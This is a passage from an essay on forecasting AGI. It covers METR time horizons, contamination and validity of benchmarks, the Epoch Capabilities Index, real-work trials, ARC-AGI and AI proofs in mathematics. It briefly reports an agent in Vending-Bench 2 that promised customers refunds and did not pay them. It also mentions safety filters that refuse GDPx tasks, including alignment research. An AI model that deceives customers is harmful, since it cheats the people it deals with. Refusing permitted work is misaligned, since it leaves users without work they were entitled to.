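Using this trend to predict when AGI will arrive requires a target task length, and forecasters' targets differ by several orders of magnitude. One target they use for the automated coder, an AI that would do all of a developer's programming, is 125 years of work. Getting there from tasks that take a working week would require another 12.6 doublings, or nearly four years if each takes 3.6 months.

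Many forecasters expect later doublings to take less time than earlier ones. An AGI could presumably work on a project for as long as people can, which means it could complete tasks of any length and its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate but notices and repairs 90 per cent of them. Raising that share to 95 per cent halves the number of uncorrected mistakes and so doubles the horizon. Raising it to 97.5 per cent doubles the horizon again, as does raising it to 98.75. If the share rises by one percentage point a month, the doublings take 5 months, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the horizon becomes infinite after ten months. People seem to be good at such repairs. They succeeded about half the time on METR's 90-minute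 tasks and more than 20 per cent of the time on its 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would imply less than 1 per cent. Ord, who noticed the pattern, adds that it could also come from mixing the results of stronger and weaker people.

Another possible reason for shorter doublings is that AI is speeding up AI research, as METR examined at Anthropic.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's chart already hides some of this. Because people also fail at long tasks, the post compares AI with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50 per cent. By that standard, its estimates of when AI will reach human-level performance on METR's tasks fall in 2026. People completed just over half of their attempts at the longer tasks, but METR says that many failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so the human success rates used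 in this comparison probably understate what a committed professional could do.

The claim that growth must eventually speed up doesn't specify when or by how much. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and according to METR, changing this setting alone can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

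| Each doubling compared with the last | Working month | Working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 7 months | 13 months | 2028 |
| 10% shorter | 7 months | 16 months | 2029 |
| Same length | 7 months | 20 months | 2030 |
| 10% longer | 8 months | 26 months | 2033 |
| 20% longer | 8 months | 33 months | 2040 |
| 30% longer | 9 months | 41 months | 2053 |

All six assumptions give nearly the same date for when AI will complete tasks that take a working month, so the result in 2027 will do little to show which assumption is right. For tasks that take 125 years, the predicted dates are spread over a quarter of a century.

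Past data do not settle the matter either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several curves to the models in METR's January collection. An exponential curve and two faster ones matched the results about equally well, but the exponential reached a 125-year horizon in 2032, while the faster ones reached it in late 2029 and mid-2030. A curve that reaches infinity on a definite date also fitted, but the data barely constrained that date. METR's own comparison, which used models from 2019 to March 2025, found that an exponential fitted much better than a curve of that kind.

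People who expect doublings to keep getting shorter can cite the chart's upward bend around 2024, but the bend coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and could be a single change of pace. If doublings were steadily getting shorter, the doubling time should have kept falling. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was about three months in January 2026 and is now 3.6 months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Slower growth in compute after about 2028 could also lengthen doublings before any tendency to shorten outweighed that effect.

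The longest targets are hard even to define. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas people who spend months on a project usually work with others and change their plans as they learn more. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project under the usual supervision, or that it can do the whole job without any. METR says in a note that its tasks provide no way to tell which.

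## Whether benchmark scores show ability at real work

People care about test results such as time horizons and exam scores mostly for what they imply about jobs. Transformer notes that people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A good score might not support that conclusion. The model may have seen the answers, or its developer may have trained it for the test. The test may also be too easy to show further progress, or it may measure something other than the ability it is named for.

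### How a score can mislead

Contamination happens when test questions get into the training data, so that a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones did about as well on both. OpenAI's models have also solved several mathematics problems that nobody had solved before. They couldn't have memorised those answers, so contamination can't be the main explanation for recent progress in mathematics.

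A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Saturation usually hides progress rather than exaggerating it, but it also affects which tests people build next. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. A low score on a new test therefore doesn't mean that AI is far below human level. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) advertises the difficulty of GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best model scored only 12 per cent on the day GDPx was released. That leaves plenty of room to tell future models apart, but the score is hard to interpret without one for human professionals.

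Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the source of most of METR's longer tasks publishes a description of each one. In early 2025 METR had only six samples between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. A developer could have lengthened its model's time horizon by training on such contests. The model would have gained a real but narrow skill, which the chart would have shown as a general improvement in software work.

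Even a new, difficult test that nobody has trained for may not measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. On GDPx, for example, some models score lower because their safety filters block certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those fields, and think that either ranking could be called the correct one. An employer may prefer the first, since a model that refuses a task can't do it for them, but a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do should prefer the second.

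### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test covers the whole period of interest, because old tests saturate and early models score near zero on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by joining about 40 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values that best match all the known results. Epoch AI then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

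The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 140 and 160 and *s* = 0.15.

| Model's ECI | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 18% | 1% |
| 150 | 82% | 18% |
| 170 | 99% | 82% |

Scores on the easier test rise clearly over the first 20-point step but barely over the second, while scores on the harder test rise mostly over the second. Models near 150 get informative scores on both tests, which links the two and lets the index keep rising after the easier one saturates.

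Wiblin prefers the ECI to any other single measure, and says it has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Wiblin concedes that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI, for example, found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled from April 2024.

Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but not of a fault they share. If most of the benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with definite answers, so does the index. Individual benchmarks are also often poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks, verified one and judged three to be flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

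A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software, so the overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model to write code. If the subject scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

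The ECI has the problem that Lewis identified in all measures of capability. Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if the assumed curve is right. Epoch AI could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and fit the same results just as well. The models would stay in the same order, but the size of the acceleration would change. The ECI is therefore better evidence that models have kept improving than that they have improved at any particular rate.

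### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Programs that check work automatically can grade both a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and its answers on a benchmark. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, so average benchmark scores will tend to overstate progress in work as a whole.

Wiblin thinks the best single predictor of where AI advances fastest may be feedback density, meaning how much information a model gets about whether it is succeeding. Choosing a research direction has very low feedback density, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Developers can still train models on such work by having people or other models rate the results, but then they reward whatever impresses the rater.

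Another cause, besides checkability, is that AI companies have put more effort into programming than into any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because the companies want to automate their own research. Some checkable work also remains hard for AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved watching over training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Programs can test much of that software for speed and correct output, so the agents should have done better if checkability were the only cause.

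The most direct evidence comes from grading the same work in two ways. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38 per cent of attempts, but none of the passing work that METR's staff reviewed was good enough to add to the project as it stood. It lacked documentation, for instance, or adequate tests of its own. METR also found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original collection, and warns that most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks that a program can score.

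### Trials of messier work

Several groups have built tests that are closer to real work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a person about seven hours and produces something an employer would use, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71 per cent.

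GDPval leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult, although its results look close to parity with professionals. Each task comes with a full written brief and the necessary files, and the model has no clients to question or colleagues to consult. Kan and colleagues also object to the choice of occupations. GDPval selects them by their share of the economy, whereas GDPx covers 11 fields in which its designers expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and financial trading. By 26 November the best score on GDPx had risen from 12 to 19.3 per cent, still far below the GDPval results. Both tests use realistic professional tasks, so the choice of tasks and the strictness of marking must account for much of the difference. For example, GDPx marks its law and finance tasks as either right or wrong, while a GDPval entry only has to match a professional's work.

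Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a business going. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, manage stock and deal with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a record at the time. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The score is easy to check even though the work is messy, but its validity is limited because it can reward conduct that few owners would want from a manager. Opus 4.6, for example, made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them.

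Real businesses have been even harder for AI to run. In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The business lost roughly a fifth of its starting money. AI managers have since run a shop and a café open to the public, where they handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin counts these trials among the best attempts to measure the gap between clean and messy work, and concludes that AI still struggles to run a business. The trials are more useful for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are, because one café can't provide a success rate and a good location could make up for bad management.

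In a more controlled trial, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that the organisation does regularly, from designing graphics to planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to find the background themselves and use the organisation's usual tools. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

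The trial covered only eleven tasks from one research organisation, but it shows that an AI system with the best scores on 40 benchmarks can still produce work that a demanding employer would reject. It also shows considerable progress. In February Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, AI met two thirds of the trial's criteria, although the tasks and marking were different and an article that meets two thirds of the criteria can still be unusable.

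METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at rating the arguments. Yet METR also described the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being worth using. A fully automated AI researcher would have to do this kind of work well, and one of METR's researchers expects trends in it to remain hard to establish.

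### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam tried to measure how far benchmark trends depart from real work. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's tasks, then compared these estimates with data on how AI performs for staff at OpenAI and Google. For matched models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening and concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong.

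OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) as two reports, in September and November. The November report gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other rows come from drawing an S-shaped curve, like the ones METR uses, through each pair of figures. This assumes that the tasks in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

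| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so that figure is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data. But the 50% horizon is eight times longer. It doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run estimate of seven. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and it is the less certain of the two because it lies far below the two-hour tasks where the curve starts.

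If the curve is roughly right, agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones. One possible reason, which Naam considers, is that some requests are impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or may leave out something the agent needs. If a fifth of the tasks at each length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16.

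It is also doubtful that the two sides of Naam's comparison measure the same thing. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers to each task, whereas OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to estimate how long "a human would take". If that human is one of OpenAI's own researchers, the units are very different. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. This could remove most of the gap between OpenAI's 50% horizon and the working week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. At 80%, it would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. However, the ratio comes from a few repairs to METR's own software and may differ for AI research.

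The two measures also differ in whether agents get human help. Agents in METR's tests work alone from complete instructions. A researcher at OpenAI may type one line and plan to correct the agent later, because that is quicker than writing full instructions. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one such intervention. Some of those agents might have finished alone with better instructions, but others clearly would have failed without help.

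OpenAI's trend is also uncertain, because its researchers choose which tasks to delegate and the mix changed during the year. Success rates would rise if researchers learned what agents were good at, and fall if they gave better agents harder work. Nobody directly measured the 26.7 hours on METR's side of the comparison. Naam converted it from ECI scores, and ErnestScribbler found that the underlying horizons can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

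Naam is right that a long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can reliably do a researcher's work of the same length. But the "33 times" figure compares measurements of two different quantities. After allowing for how familiar people are with the work, the true gap could be small, or as large as Naam estimates if OpenAI's times, like METR's, are for people new to the work.

### What the gap means for forecasts

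If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at the same rate for clean and messy work, the gap between the two pushes the forecast date back by a fixed number of doublings, as it does for visual computer use.

| Gap between clean and messy work | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
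| 133 times | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

If the gap between benchmark scores and ability at real work stays constant, even Naam's largest comparison with OpenAI would delay the forecast by two to four years. That delay would refute the shortest timelines but give little support to the long ones. METR's early data offer some support for a constant gap, since agents scored lower on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on cleaner ones.

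If the gap is growing, the delay grows too. At OpenAI's implied rate of five months per doubling, the 50% horizon would grow from 2.2 hours to a working month in about 31 months, in the spring of 2029. METR's fast trend reaches the same length in mid-2027. At its pace between March and October, the 80% horizon would take about 14 years to reach that length. None of these dates deserves much confidence, because each depends on two pairs of success rates from a changing set of tasks. But they show that the required reliability could matter far more for real work than it does on METR's tests, where the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

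People who expect AGI soon reply that results on practical tasks are rising as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for the previous model. Results on GDPx and METR's judgement tasks have also improved. These gains do not by themselves show that the gap between clean and practical tasks is narrowing, because scores on clean tasks are rising too.

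They can also point to revenue. Wiblin reports that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026, and probably charging more than twice what it cost to answer each request. Customers would not spend that much on something useless, but an agent that often fails can still be worth paying for. Suppose an agent has a 46 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task, and its user spends half an hour writing the instructions and checking the result. On average the user saves about 50 minutes per attempt, before the cost of the agent. Revenue therefore shows that AI is useful to people who supervise it, which is a much lower standard than doing the job unsupervised.

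Better evidence would come from giving successive models the same messy tasks, with the same graders and the same standard. Epoch AI has started doing this, and the most informative result would be the share of finished work that its staff could use unchanged. AI companies could publish success rates at every task length for a fixed mix of work, along with how often people intervened and how long each job would take an employee who knows the project. Naam wants Anthropic in particular to release data as detailed as OpenAI's. If the gap between benchmarks and real work is closing, time horizons on that fixed mix should double faster than those on METR's tasks, and agents should fail far fewer of the jobs that take a person only 15 minutes.

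## Whether current methods lack something general intelligence needs

An agent that fails at messy work may only need more training. Some critics think the problem goes deeper: current methods leave out an ability that general intelligence requires, and more compute won't supply it. Premise 3 of the argument from scaling would then fail even if every trend continued. The argument has the same form whichever ability the critic names:

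1. AGI requires this ability.
2. Current methods cannot produce it at any scale developers could afford.
3. Current methods therefore cannot produce AGI.

François Chollet, a computer scientist who designs reasoning tests for AI, argues that current methods are poor at learning from few examples. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument about learning on the job, as did Dwarkesh Patel until he changed his mind in November 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that neural networks can reason reliably about problems very different from their training data, and Yann LeCun doubts that models trained on text can understand the physical world. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) makes most of these arguments and adds that language models have no original insights.

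| Ability | Why AGI would need it | Why more scale would not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | New problems come with few precedents | Pretraining stores patterns, and a new problem may match none of them |
| Learning on the job | People become good at a job by doing it | A model's parameters stay fixed after training |
| Reasoning far from the training data | The world keeps changing | Networks fill in between examples they have seen |
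| A model of the physical world | Planning means predicting what actions will do | Text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting |
| Original insight | Research depends on new ideas | Models trained to imitate text recombine what people wrote |

### Learning from few examples

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can have a skill because its training covered the subject thoroughly, whereas intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the pursuit of ever-larger models blurred this distinction. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure intelligence in this sense. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle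 has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format, but its rules take several steps to apply and people need about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first try, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly.

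The table combines figures that Chollet gave in 2024, quoted in Willison (2024), with later figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the shared setup for ARC-AGI-3, every model uses the same minimal software and must select which notes to carry forward. In the developer's setup, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long.

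| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, shared setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – | – |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | – | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
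| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and in the developer's setup, needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. The run cost about $17,300. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,000 completed games. Astra therefore learned from less experience than people did, but cost much more.

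The price of solving the older puzzles has fallen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later four teams passed 85 per cent, without internet access and on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard after running for twelve hours on four graphics chips.

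Chollet was right about pretraining. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the latest models still do poorly even on version 1 if they cannot reason before answering. Scores rose because of reinforcement learning and long reasoning at inference. Whether that refutes premise 2 depends on whether these techniques count as "current methods" or as the new idea that Chollet said was missing. In either case the improvement came quickly, since GPT-4o scored 5 per cent and o3 scored 75.7 per cent in the same year.

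High scores on the first two versions may exaggerate the ability. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, and the Foundation suspects something like this has happened. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while solving a puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned them. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small also gives the suspicion some support. It scored 81.7 per cent on version 2 but 2.6 per cent on version 3, so its skill at the puzzles did not carry over to the games. The leading models do well on both, although their developers could have generated practice games too.

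Bouchard compares how much experience AI systems and people need to learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft to reach the top league. A professional player who had spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to the age of 35 would have played for 23 years, so Bouchard concludes that people learn over 2,500 times faster. His comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the player's brain, and AlphaStar started with no general knowledge. A pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person.

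Pretraining still needs far more text than anyone could read. This matters little where text is plentiful, but more for work that leaves few records. Bouchard gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps nearly all sessions out of any dataset. Some researchers are working directly on learning from less data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small network that started from random parameters, trained only on the benchmark's puzzles and scored 44 per cent.

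### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use at first and become valuable after months of correction, but a language model begins its hundredth task for a company with the same parameters as its first. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. In an interview with Patel that year, Sutton objected to learning by imitation at all, arguing that a system trained to predict what people would say has no goal in the world and never finds out whether it was right. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection because it rewards models for results, but it stops when the developer releases the model.

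Researchers have found it hard to let a model keep learning during use, because training a network on new material damages what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After ordinary training on new facts, their model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the small part of the model's memory most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent. However, they tested separate facts, which are easier to add than skill at a job.

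Developers have mostly improved the model's notes rather than changing its parameters, and results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much this can achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its past reasoning and condense long records. Frieder's agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs to files and reread them later. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent, although the harness reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

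None of these modifications changed the model's parameters, so the apparent inability to learn was partly poor record-keeping. But a person can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, while a job lasts for years. If a job produces 10,000 tokens of relevant messages, documents and results an hour, a working year produces 20 million tokens, 20 times as many as a model with a million-token limit can read at once. The agent therefore has to choose what to keep, and some of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down.

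Companies could also collect the experience of many agents and train the next model on it. The models would then learn only every few months, but every copy would benefit from what each had learned, which no human workforce can manage. Companies would need permission to use their customers' data and a way to tell which of an agent's many decisions led to a good result.

### Reasoning far from the training data

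According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model already knows the field well and the model can get exact feedback on whether its answers are right. The Foundation finds this strange, because it thinks human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject. That contrast seems too sharp, since a clever person who knows no chemistry can't plan the synthesis of a drug either. But the person can learn the chemistry, which involves the two abilities already discussed.

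Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, in which separate symbols stand for objects and rules. GPT-6 Astra seems to build such models. While playing the ARC games, it invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in what order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". This result supports the view that good reasoning uses symbols. It also counts against the idea that neural networks cannot learn to use symbols through training, unless OpenAI built in some symbolic machinery. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

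Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks and the best results where a program can check the answer. The evidence from messy work so far fits this. Outsiders can't directly test the claim about distance from the training data because the leading developers don't publish that data. Testing on problems nobody has solved avoids part of this difficulty, since no training text can contain the solution.

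### A model of the physical world

LeCun compares a language model with a small child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text in a large training set. The child has learned from this how objects fall, break and block one another, while the model has learned only what people thought worth writing down. LeCun wants systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what happens next instead of every pixel. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company based on this idea. Bouchard adds that no model yet learns from video as well as language models learn from text, and that nobody knows when one will.

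The evidence here is thinner than for the other abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 games use simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the leading models work out how unfamiliar objects behave by watching them. But the games are two-dimensional, wait for the player to move and always respond to a given move the same way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 75 on an early test of how well language models can understand, plan and act in the real world. The organisation is already adding harder tasks. Models could do well on such a test and still learn about the world inefficiently, as LeCun believes they do.

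Premise 1 is also questionable for this ability, because most definitions of AGI cover only non-physical work. A system could meet them without being able to load a dishwasher. The objection then applies only to office work that depends on physical understanding, such as designing a machine part.

### Original insight

In a November 2025 essay, Bouchard asked why the trillions of tokens written by language models did not contain a single idea that was both new and correct in any scientific or technical field. Bouchard doubted that a million times more compute would produce the first.

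Mathematics answered the question within a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. Three results on famous open problems suggest that the gap was small, at least in mathematics:

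- **The unit-distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026.
- **Navier–Stokes.** In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours.
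- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude in November.

The survey of AI researchers from December 2024 had put the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind at about 2054.

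The claim that language models cannot produce a correct new idea is therefore false. It is less clear how much of the originality was the models' own. Alpöge supplied the strategy for the Riemann proof, adapting an argument that had already worked for a simpler version of the problem, and Claude moved ahead of Alpöge in the final stages. On Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Human mathematicians also build on one another's methods, so using earlier ideas does not make a proof unoriginal. But people posed all three problems. The Erdős problem dates from 1946, and the official wording of the Navier–Stokes prize problem dates from 2000.

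It also matters that a program can check a proof. The Riemann proof was first released as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it with two separately written programs and found no errors. A later version of 76,000 lines passed six such programs. Human understanding of the proof is well behind this verification. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

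A low success rate is tolerable when answers can be checked. If one attempted proof in a thousand is right, 5,000 independent attempts have a better than 99 per cent chance of including a correct one, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone has to pick the right idea out of about a thousand wrong ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. A success rate of one in eleven is remarkable for open problems, but testing eleven theories in the laboratory for every one that worked would be impractical for a biologist.

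These results leave open whether AI can find a question worth asking or invent a concept that people adopt. According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC Prize say AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They are designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test what they call the "invention gap" with tasks that need a new idea, not just known ones.

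### Whether the remaining barriers will fall

AI models have been overcoming the barriers people name in less and less time. It took five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 in the developer's setup. In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous", and GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

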